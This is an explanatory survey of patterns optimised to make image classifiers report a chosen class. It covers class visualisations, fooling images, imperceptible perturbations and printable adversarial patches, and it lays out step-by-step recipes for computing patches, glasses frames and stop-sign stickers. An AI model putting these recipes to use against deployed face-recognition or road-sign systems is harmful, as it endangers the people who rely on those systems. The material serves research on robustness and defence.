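# Patterns designed to trigger one class in an image classifier, and how they differ from adversarial examples

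## How a classifier scores an image, and how that score can be pushed up

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one class from a fixed list, such as "toaster", "tiger" or "warplane". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, are set by training on labelled photographs. Researchers most often test classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes.

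After training, anyone who has the weights can keep them fixed and optimise the image instead, adjusting it until the classifier reports a chosen class, called the target class. The resulting designed pattern may be a whole image, a sticker to place in a scene, or a texture for an object's surface. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, computed a sticker that makes a classifier report "toaster" when the sticker is placed on a table beside a banana. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, instead used almost the same calculation to make objects easier for a classifier to name correctly.

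### From pixels to probabilities

An image reaches the classifier as a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel in greyscale and three per pixel in colour. From these the network computes one raw score for each class, the logit. Logits can be negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

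$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$ and $p_j$ its probability. The class with the largest logit always gets the largest probability.

In the *Softmax Regression* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, a greyscale image of two by two pixels gets the logits 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 21%, 69% and 10%, so the classifier outputs "chicken". Adding the same amount to all three logits would not change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. A class can therefore become more probable if its own logit rises or if the other logits fall.

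The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the probabilities fit a given label. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to that label:

$$L(x, y) = -\log p_y$$

The loss in the example is 0.37 if the label is "chicken" and about 2.3 if it is "dog". Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the true labels. But the formula also works with false labels, so the designer of a pattern can use any class as the label.

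### The gradient with respect to the pixels

To determine how to adjust the weights, a training program computes a gradient, which is a list of numbers, one per weight. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The algorithm that computes the gradient, backpropagation, can also produce one number per pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes its method for generating images as similar to training, except that the optimisation changes the input image while the weights stay fixed.

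The small example shows how it works. Let all four pixels be mid-grey, 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let each logit be a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. These made-up weights reproduce the textbook's logits:

| Class | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Constant | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Chicken | 1 | 3 | −2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
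| Dog | −2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

Suppose the target class is "dog". The gradient of the dog logit is the dog row of weights, so brightening pixels 2 and 3 and darkening pixels 1 and 4 raises that logit. Changing each pixel by 0.1 raises it from 0.3 to 1.0. But the probability of "dog" rises only to 22%, because brightening pixel 2 raises the chicken logit three times as much as the dog logit.

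The gradient of the loss also depends on the scores of the other classes. Its value with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the label, which for the label "dog" is (0.21, 0.69, −0.90). Multiplying each of these by the matching row of weights and adding up the columns gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, roughly 2.9, 1.0, −3.9 and 2.3. A positive number means that brightening the pixel raises the loss, so darkening pixels 1, 2 and 4 and brightening pixel 3 lowers it. One step of 0.1 gives the logits 1.0, 1.4 and 0.8, with "dog" at 25%. A second step in the same directions gives 1.0, 0.6 and 1.3, and the classifier now reports "dog" because it has the highest probability, 45%.

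So it matters whether a designer pushes up the logit or the probability. Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit because they wanted pictures of what the network associates with a class, and the probability can rise merely because the other classes are suppressed. Suppressing them is fine if the only goal is for the target class to score highest, and Brown and colleagues maximised the logarithm of the probability, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss.

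The logits in a real network are not weighted sums of the pixels, but Simonyan and colleagues point out that a weighted sum is still a usable approximation close to any particular image, using the gradient at that image as the weights. The approximation gets worse farther from that image, so most methods take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

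The two steps above changed every pixel by a fifth of the full range from black to white, which anyone would notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why much smaller changes are enough in large images. If a logit is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and each value moves by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the logit, the logit rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. For the dog logit above, that is 0.1 × 1.75 × 4 = 0.7. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Moving each by 1/255, the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record, would give the same rise with weights averaging only 0.0012. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for this arithmetic to apply to them too, and they used a perturbation of about 1/255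 per value to change the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, gave to a photograph.

An image altered in this way is an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines one as a natural-looking input, made by applying a small, well-crafted perturbation to a real example, that leads the model to a wrong output. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, says only that the perturbation is "often" minimal. NIST's looser wording is safer, since researchers also use "adversarial" for conspicuous stickers. "Imperceptible perturbation" is the more exact name for the small kind.

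*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example". Its method searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network report a chosen label, while keeping all pixel values in the valid range. In one set of examples, the network labelled very different photographs "ostrich" after such changes. The paper also tested whether the size of the change could explain the effect. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right when random noise made them hardly readable, but it got none right after perturbations less than a tenth as strong that were computed for that particular classifier. The effect depends on the direction of the change, which the gradient supplies.

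Later work mostly turned the problem round, fixing the permitted size of the change and then pushing the loss as far as it would go. The standard recipe is projected gradient descent. For a target class $c$, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(x^{t}, c)\big)$$

Each iteration computes the gradient of the loss at the current image, moves every pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss on $c$, and then applies the projection $\Pi$, which pulls back any value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original image. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used pixel values from 0 to 255 and changed them by 1 per iteration, with 20 iterations for a bound of 16. They kept to bounds of 16 or less in their experiments with printed and photographed images, because people see such changes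 as slight noise, if at all.

Taking a single step of size $\varepsilon$ instead gives the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which needs little computation but is much weaker. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that the one-step method, with no target class, caused errors on about 63% to 69% of ImageNet images, whereas repeated steps towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability caused errors on more than 99%.

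The loss is a complicated function of the pixels, so projected gradient descent could in principle stall at a poor solution where another search might do much better. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested this by restarting the procedure from 100,000 random points within the bound around each of several small images. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar values of the loss. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no method relying on gradients alone would find much better solutions, though they granted that isolated better ones might exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls projected gradient descent the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

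All of this requires the model's weights, because the attacker needs them to compute the gradient. Researchers call an attack with access to the weights white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and read the model's answers. NIST lists two ways to work without the weights. The attacker can estimate the gradient from many queries, or make the pattern on a different model and hope that it transfers.

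### Targeted or untargeted, one image or many

The recipe above is a targeted attack because it lowers the loss on a chosen class. An untargeted attack raises the loss on the true class and accepts any wrong class as the result. In the formula, the minus sign becomes a plus and the true label replaces $c$. On ImageNet, the resulting mistakes can be uninteresting. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of one breed of sled dog mistaken for another, and they targeted the least likely class partly to get more interesting mistakes, such as a dog mistaken for an aeroplane.

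*Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of the field by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), defines the attack success rate for targeted attacks as the share of altered images that the classifier assigns to the chosen class, and for untargeted attacks as the share that it misclassifies. A rate of 80% is therefore a far stronger result for a targeted attack.

An image-specific perturbation is computed for one image and must be recomputed for each new one. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works when added to most images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) requires that the perturbation's size stay below a set limit and that it change the label of a randomly drawn natural image with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ is the tolerated failure rate. In the paper's experiments, the limit was a change of 10 per pixel value,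 while the largest value in an image averaged about 250. The definition requires only that the label change, so a universal perturbation in this sense is untargeted. A pattern can also be both universal and targeted, as the toaster sticker is.

### Three design choices

A single formula covers nearly all designed patterns. Generalising slightly from the one that Brown and colleagues give for patches, the designer looks for the pattern $q$ that solves

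$$\max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\big[\log P(c \mid A(q, x, t))\big]$$

$A$ is the rule for putting the pattern into an image $x$ under conditions $t$, such as position, size and angle. $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of permitted patterns, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and $c$ is the target class. The designer has to decide what may change, which images to average over, and whether $c$ is a false or true class for those images.

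$A$ and $\mathcal{Q}$ together determine what may change. For an imperceptible perturbation, $A$ adds the pattern to the whole image and $\mathcal{Q}$ limits the change in each pixel value to $\varepsilon$. For a patch, $A$ overwrites one region, where pixels can take any value. Kurakin and colleagues similarly contrast their own work, which altered all pixels a little, with a project by other researchers that made large changes to only the pixels on a pair of glasses frames. For the surface of an object, $A$ has to be a graphics program that wraps a texture around a three-dimensional model and renders it against a background. Salman and colleagues note that rendering typically has no exact gradient, so they used a linear approximation.

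How widely the pattern works depends on what the average covers. Averaging over one image under one set of conditions gives an image-specific perturbation. Averaging over many photographs, with random positions, sizes and angles, is called expectation over transformation, and it favours a pattern that does not depend on any particular photograph or placement. In practice, the program draws a new image and placement at each step and computes the gradient with respect to the pattern. Brown and colleagues observe that a patch meant to work in any scene, at any location and on an unfamiliar model has to be much larger than a change meant to cause any error in one known image on one known model.

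The mathematics is the same whether the target class is true or false. The usual untargeted attack maximises the loss on the true class, and Salman and colleagues present their method as this attack with the sign reversed, since it minimises that loss. Their method also has the same form as a targeted attack, which minimises the loss on a class the designer picks, except that they pick the correct class.

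| Designed pattern | What may change | Averaged over | Target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole synthesised image | Every pixel, with no original to stay close to | Nothing, as there is no underlying scene | Neither true nor false, as the image shows no real object |
| Adversarial patch | One region, freely | Many images, positions, sizes and angles | False |
| Helpful patch | One region, freely; in a related method, an object's surface | Many images of the class, with random positions and angles | True |
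| Imperceptible perturbation | Every pixel, each by a small bounded amount | One image, or many if universal | False; any wrong class will do if untargeted |

Brown and colleagues also describe a mixed case, the camouflaged patch. Like any other patch, it is confined to one region, but its pixels may differ only by a limited amount from a picture chosen in advance.

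## Whole images synthesised for one class

A designed pattern has the most freedom when it fills the whole image, because the result then depends only on the classifier, the objective and the search. Simonyan and colleagues synthesised such images for the classes of an ImageNet network in 2013. For a target class $c$, they looked for the image $I$ that solves

$$\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

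Here $S_c(I)$ is the logit of the class, $\lVert I \rVert_2^2$ is the sum of the squared pixel values, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily large values are penalised. The network took images with the average training image subtracted, so an all-zero image represented that average. Simonyan and colleagues started from the all-zero image, optimised it by gradient ascent, and added the average back at the end.

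The penalty matters because a logit may have no upper limit. If the logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights $w$, it can keep growing as the pixel values grow. With the penalty, the best image is $w/(2\lambda)$, a scaled copy of the class's weights. For the dog weights in the previous section and $\lambda = 10$, the pixel values are −0.1, 0.05, 0.15 and −0.05, measured from the average image. A real network has no such formula, and the search finds only a local optimum. The published pictures show pieces of a class, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, sometimes repeated across the image.

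### Why the logit and not the probability

In the textbook example, "dog" can become more probable in several ways:

| Change | Cat | Chicken | Dog | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 10% |
| Raise dog by 3 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 70% |
| Lower cat and chicken by 3 | −2.0 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Lower cat and chicken by 5, dog by 1 | −4.0 | −2.8 | −0.7 | 86% |

In the last row, "dog" is very probable although its own logit has fallen. An ImageNet classifier has 999 other logits that can be lowered to make a class more probable. Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising the probability, and the class was not visually prominent in the resulting images.

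Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better pictures from logits but were less sure why. They suggested that softmax may simply be harder to optimise through. However, an equivalent objective that is usually easier to optimise worked no better than the raw probability, which counts somewhat against that idea. They also found that probabilities work well as an objective when an image generator strongly constrains the search.

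### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tried to produce images that a network would classify with high confidence, and had hoped that the images would be recognisable. They tested LeNet, a network for handwritten digits, and AlexNet, an ImageNet network. Their main method was an evolutionary search, which needs no gradient. It stores the best image so far for each class, randomly alters one of them, and runs the result through the network. If the new image scores higher for any class, it replaces the stored image for that class.

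They encoded the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel's values mutate independently. In the indirect encoding, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, so one mutation can change the whole picture, and the network easily produces symmetric and repeating patterns. People had already used the indirect encoding to breed recognisable pictures on the website Picbreeder.

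On digits, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that look nothing like handwriting. ImageNet was harder. The direct encoding reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although for 45 classes it produced images that looked like television static and scored at least 99%. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs that it classifies correctly is 86.7%, so confidence alone would not distinguish the indirectly encoded images from these photographs. Gradient ascent on the class probability also produced mostly unrecognisable images, with a confidence of 99.99%.

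Nguyen and colleagues called these "fooling images". The 2023 paper *Fooling Examples* treats them as fundamentally different from adversarial examples, which it defines as images that people label correctly but the classifier mislabels.

The images do share some features with their target class. The one for "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the repeated elements, the network's confidence often dropped a little. They concluded that the networks respond more to small and medium-sized features than to an object's overall structure. If overall structure mattered more, a remote control with far too many buttons should have scored lower than one with a normal number.

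How often people agree with the network about fooling images depends on the labels they can choose from. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 of the indirectly encoded images, each with the network's label and a random label from another image. People picked the network's label 74% of the time. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data from this test and a harder version. When people could choose from all 48 labels, they agreed with the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected from guessing. Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own test with four labels per image. Agreement was 50% when the wrong labels were random. It fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance, when the wrong labels shared the image's visible features, such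 as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for an orange curve that the network labelled "volcano". The colours and shapes let people rule out some labels but seldom settle on one, while the network gave one of 1,000 labels more than 99% confidence.

### Why a high score does not require a resemblance

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier learns only the boundaries between classes. It estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an image $x$, but not $p(x)$, the probability that an image like $x$ occurs. There are about $10^{1888}$ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, and the digit network trained on 60,000 of them. Those examples constrain the scores only for real digits and images much like them. The region that the network classifies as "3" can therefore be vastly larger than the part that real threes occupy,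 and a search that only increases the score may leave that part.

Nguyen and colleagues retrained both networks with an extra class for fooling images, which should help if the problem is missing training data. For digits, they repeated this until they had 15 networks, but evolution kept finding new fooling images, and the median confidence for the last network was still 99.15%. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 Picbreeder images into the extra class, although it had never trained on pictures like them. It had learned the general look of the indirect encoding, which helps against that encoding but may not help against fooling images made in another way.

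A model that also estimated $p(x)$, the probability of the image itself, could give less weight to its label for an improbable image. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this on ImageNet because the generative models of 2014 could not handle its images.

### Making the images look like the class

When Olah and colleagues optimised images without constraints, the results were full of high-frequency noise. They do not fully understand why, but the noise seems to come partly from layers that shrink the image, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. *Probing the Probes* (2025) still reports such noise from naive optimisation.

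The simplest remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image slightly at every step. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random during the search, so that only features that survive these changes can build up. Nguyen and colleagues found that a penalty on large pixel values made the images more recognisable but lowered the average confidence to 98.6%. With stronger blurring, many classes never reached 99% confidence, but some of the images were clearer.

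Smoothness does not always prevent an object from repeating across the image. In *Saliency-Driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Tamboli and colleagues (2020) found that an image synthesised for "Madagascar cat" showed two cats after 100 steps, three after 200 and four after 500. The logit rose both because the features got stronger and because more pixels showed them. Addepalli and colleagues got a single animal by confining the changes to one growing region.

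Other methods rely more on real photographs. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO, which fixes the strengths at values typical of natural images and optimises only the positions. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the image until the activations inside the network are distributed much as they are for real photographs of the class, rather than maximising the class score.

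Görgün and colleagues then checked how often the network itself assigned each method's images to the target class. They did the same with CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. The table gives their results for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-L-16, a newer type of network called a vision transformer.

| Images | ResNet-50 itself | CLIP, on ResNet-50's images | ViT-L-16 itself | CLIP, on ViT-L-16's images |
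|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues' method | 21% | 7% | 25% | 2% |
| MACO | 29% | 13% | 44% | 4% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% | 99.8% | 68% |
| Real photographs | – | 69% | – | 65% |

The low figures in the first two rows seem surprising, since both methods maximise the target logit of the same network that then classifies the images. According to Görgün and colleagues, the images also contain irrelevant features that lead the network to other classes. Because the objective uses the target logit rather than the probability, it does not prevent another class's logit from rising further.

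VITAL's images were also the easiest to interpret in a study with 58 participants. But they were modelled on photographs of the class, so their resemblance to it is weaker evidence of what the classifier alone has learned. The same doubt applies to methods that use image generators. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a text prompt for the generator Stable Diffusion so that the resulting picture maximises the probability of the target class. The generator makes the picture realistic whatever the classifier has learned, and Olah and colleagues had already warned that with such methods it may be unclear which parts came from the classifier.

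### Adversarially trained classifiers

Researchers can also change the classifier instead of the search. In adversarial training, the program replaces each training image with a slightly altered version that makes the loss as high as possible, and trains the network to give that version the correct label. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 this way. They then started from blurry random images with the typical colours and layout of a class, and ran projected gradient descent towards that class. This produced recognisable animals and objects without a smoothness penalty or a generator.

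Their scores against BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, were mixed. Their Inception Score, which rewards images that a separate classifier labels confidently, was 259 against BigGAN's 233. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), was 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the high Inception Score to their images being essentially adversarial examples, which tend to transfer to the classifier that computes the score.

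Adversarial training fits the explanation about missing data, because it supplies labels for the images that a gradient search reaches first. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that raising a class's probability on an adversarially trained network adds meaningful features of that class to the image, while doing so on a standard network makes imperceptible, meaningless changes. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) and *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) analyse this in terms of energy, a number calculated from the network's outputs that is low for images that are probable under the model. Adversarial examples usually have high energy, but *Your Classifier Can Do More* found that under adversarially trained classifiers their energies are nearly indistinguishable from those of clean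 images.

Here the constraint is in the model's weights, so a recognisable image is better evidence that the class score depends on visible features of the class. Depending on those features is still far from understanding the class. Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet model was only 45% accurate, and they warn that a network trained on too simple a task may rely on backgrounds instead of objects. They saw this in some classifiers trained to tell horses from zebras.

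### Models that combine images and text

With CLIP, the target can be any description, because the search can maximise the similarity between the model's representations of an image and a sentence. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) got the usual noise when they optimised the pixels directly. They then built the image as a sum of layers with different resolutions, from a single pixel stretched over the whole image to the full 224 by 224 pixels, and optimised all the layers together under random shifts and noise. After 100 steps, this produced recognisable volcanic eruptions and winter streets, with no training in image generation. They concluded that such models contain hidden generative abilities. The weights do hold much information about how things look, but they also give high scores to noise. Quality varied between runs, and Fort and Whitaker have no full theory of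 why the layers help.

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) applied the technique to Gemma 3 4B, a language model that accepts images. The researchers synthesised images to match the model's internal representation of a word at a chosen layer, then asked GPT-5 to identify what the images showed. When told the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons in images made from the first layer, but almost no famous people or nationalities. Without the category, it reliably recognised only animals, and many of the images it identified would be hard for people to make out. Many of the images contained words describing the concept instead of a picture of it, a shortcut that Fort and Whitaker had to suppress in CLIP.

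## Patches that make a classifier report a chosen class in any scene

An adversarial patch covers only part of the frame, unlike the synthesised images in the previous section, which filled it, so the patch has to outweigh everything else in view. Brown and colleagues wanted a patch that an attacker could compute once and share online for others to print and use. The designer cannot know what else will be in the scene, where the patch will lie, or how large and tilted it will look to the camera, so the patch has to work across a wide range of these conditions.

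### Placing a patch on an image

The calculation needs an exact rule for placing a patch in a photograph, which Brown and colleagues call the patch application operator. It takes a patch $p$, an image $x$, a location $l$ and a transformation $t$, such as a combined rotation and resizing. It transforms the patch, then pastes it over the image at $l$.

A mask determines which pixels belong to the patch. The mask is a grid with a 1 wherever the patch is visible and a 0 everywhere else. If $\tilde p$ and $\tilde m$ are the patch and its mask after the program has resized, turned and moved them, the result is

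$$A(p, x, l, t) = \tilde m \odot \tilde p + (1 - \tilde m) \odot x$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the numbers at matching pixels. Suppose a pixel in the photograph has a brightness of 0.8 and the patch pixel on top of it has 0.3. Inside the mask the result is 0.3, and the photograph no longer matters there. Outside the mask it is still 0.8.

The mask can have any shape, and Brown and colleagues used a circle in their published code. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) point out in *ImageNet-Patch* that the masking operation is differentiable, since it only multiplies and adds. Resizing and rotating the patch are also differentiable, because each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones. Backpropagation can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel of the patch.

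As in the general formula given earlier, Brown and colleagues look for the patch with the highest average log-probability of the target class $c$. The program estimates that average from $N$ random draws:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P\big(c \mid A(p, x_i, l_i, t_i)\big)$$

Each draw picks a training photograph $x_i$, a location $l_i$ and a transformation $t_i$.

Using the logarithm can change which patch is best, because high confidence in most scenes may not make up for a bad failure in one. Suppose one patch gives "toaster" a probability of 99% in nine scenes and 0.01% in a tenth, while another gives it 60% in all ten. The first patch has the higher average probability, at 89%. But its average log-probability is −0.93, against −0.51 for the second, so the second is better by this objective. The second patch also makes the classifier report "toaster" in every scene.

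### One training step

In the code that Brown and colleagues published, the patch starts out as a uniform grey. Each step then goes like this:

1. The program draws a batch of photographs at random.
2. For each photograph it draws a size, an angle and a position for the patch. The diameter is between 10% and 100% of the width of the image, the angle is at most 22.5 degrees either way, and the patch stays inside the frame.
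3. It pastes the patch into each photograph accordingly and runs the batch through the classifier.
4. It computes the cross-entropy loss with "toaster" as the label for every photograph, whatever the photograph shows, and takes the average.
5. It computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the patch and changes the patch slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The smallest circle covers less than 1% of the image, and the largest covers 79%. Fooling the classifier is therefore nearly impossible on some steps and nearly trivial on others, which probably explains much of the fluctuation in the loss. In the published run on ResNet-50, the loss began at 15.8, fell to 2.5 after 300 steps and rose to 5.6 after 350. A comment in the code still recommends a very wide range of sizes, because that worked well in practice.

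The same loop can produce a single patch for several networks. Brown and colleagues took a step on each network in turn, and their run with five networks took 63 minutes. Pintor and colleagues added up the gradients from all their networks before each update. The average over "all scenes" can be very rough. Pintor and colleagues made each patch using only 20 photographs, one from each of 20 classes, and later tried the patches on 127 networks.

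### Where the averaging came from

Two earlier projects had already made one printed pattern work across many photographs, but only for a particular face or object.

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned fronts for glasses that made a face-recognition network identify the wearer as someone else. They first tried changing all the pixels of a face, which always worked on the computer with an average change of only 1.7 per pixel. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, which would have obscured such a small change. They therefore confined the pattern to the frames, where the colours could change a lot without looking odd.

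For each wearer, the program minimised the total loss over a set of photographs of that person. It also moved the frames by up to three pixels and turned them by up to four degrees at each iteration, so that the pattern would still work if the glasses slipped a little. Extra terms in the objective favoured smooth patterns and colours that a printer could reproduce.

Three of the researchers wore the glasses, and each avoided recognition in at least 80% of photographs, though one needed larger frames to do so against one of the two networks. Impersonating a chosen person was less reliable, with success rates from 16% to 100% depending on the wearer, the target and the network. The researchers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, and Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that the attack would be harder against a street camera. Each pair of frames was computed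 from photographs of one person's face, so the frames were useless as a general tool.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues allowed for much larger changes in distance and angle. They computed black and white stickers for a stop sign, using photographs of real signs taken under different conditions, along with artificial changes in brightness and cropping. In the laboratory, they photographed the altered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away. Their classifier, which distinguished 17 types of American road sign, reported "Speed Limit 45" every time. In video from a moving car, it did so in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

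The margins were sometimes thin. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" 37% and "Stop" 31%. The researchers cropped every image to the sign by hand before classifying it, and with roughly random crops the success rate averaged 70%. A car would also need a detector to find the sign, but this experiment tested only classifiers. The method also worked on a microwave, where a single sticker made Inception v3, an ImageNet network, report "phone" in nine of ten photographs. The researchers still designed the stickers for a specific object, with full access to the network.

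The general version of the idea, and the name expectation over transformation, come from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They started from the observation that ordinary adversarial examples often stop working after a slight change of angle or lighting. Their remedy was to include such changes in the optimisation:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\log P(c \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

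Here $x$ is the original image or surface texture, $x'$ is the altered one, and $t$ is the whole transformation that turns either one into the classifier's input. The second term penalises visible colour differences between the two after the transformation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty.

For a solid object, $t$ includes rendering the texture on a three-dimensional shape. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. Athalye and colleagues modified a renderer to output those weights, used them to compute the gradient, and drew new poses during optimisation.

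"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" altered 1,000 photographs to make Inception v3 report a randomly chosen target class, and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of size, angle, position, brightness and noise. The classifier reported the target class 96.4% of the time on average. For ten digital objects, each given textures for 20 target classes, the average over random poses was 83.4%, although some textures did far worse.

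They then 3D-printed two objects, adding camera noise and the printer's colour errors to the list of transformations. In 100 photographs of a turtle from different viewpoints, the classifier reported "rifle" in 82 and a kind of turtle in only 2. A baseball was classified as "espresso" in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10. When the target class did not come first, the answer was often close to it, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

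Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object, and their method does not guarantee success outside the chosen range. In preliminary tests, they also found that universal perturbations, which work on many photographs, do not necessarily keep working when the viewpoint changes. A pattern meant to work in any scene and placement needs to be optimized on average over both. Brown and colleagues combined the two averages and dropped the penalty on visible changes.

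### How well the patch worked

Brown and colleagues tested their patches on five ImageNet networks: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They trained one patch on all five networks together and averaged its score over the five. They trained other patches on a single network and tested them on that same network. They trained the black-box patch on four networks and tested it on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster.

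For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions into 400 randomly chosen test images and counted how often the network reported the target class. They plotted the success rates as curves, which rise with patch size. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) summarises the white-box curves as showing that a patch must cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time. The toaster picture did much worse than the optimised patches.

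Some small runs saved with the code give a rough idea of the gap. In each, the patch's diameter was half the image's width, so it covered about 20% of the image.

| Patch | Network in the test | "Toaster" ranked first | "Toaster" in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised on Xception | Xception | 15 of 16 images | 16 of 16 |
| Optimised on the four other networks | VGG19 | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
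| Picture of a toaster | Inception v3 | 1 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

These rows are not strictly comparable, since each uses a different network. The code also draws its training and test images from the same small stand-in collection, because the licence did not allow it to include the ImageNet photographs. The 400-image tests are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion.

For the physical test, Brown and colleagues used a standard colour printer to print the patch trained on all five networks. They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16 reported "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added the sticker to the table, leaving the banana in full view, it reported "toaster" with 99% confidence. The printable sticker comes with advice to keep it within 20 degrees of upright, which fits the 22.5 degrees used in training.

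This result is striking, but it is a white-box one, because VGG16 was among the five training networks. Brown and colleagues also don't report how often the printed sticker worked across many scenes. In a black-box physical test, they pointed Demitasse, a phone app made by another company, at the sticker. The patch had some effect, but only when it took up a significant part of the image. They suggest that they might have done better by optimising for printable colours, as Sharif and colleagues had done. The test changed both the network and the route through printer and camera, so it cannot show which of them weakened the patch.

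Because people would notice the ordinary patch at once, Brown and colleagues also made versions that look like tie-dye fabric in the shape of a peace sign. They added a penalty to the loss for departures from a tie-dye pattern and applied a peace-sign mask during training. They report that the disguised patch retained much of its power, but according to Karmon and colleagues, it had to cover about 35% of the image to do as well as a plain one covering 10%. Brown and colleagues doubt that an attacker would always need a disguise, since many systems run without anyone checking each image, and a person who did see the patch might take it for art.

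### Why a picture of a toaster does worse

A patch at a random position will sometimes cover the object that the classifier would otherwise have named, but the control shows that this does not explain the patch's effect. A toaster picture of the same size covers just as much and still rarely makes the classifier report "toaster".

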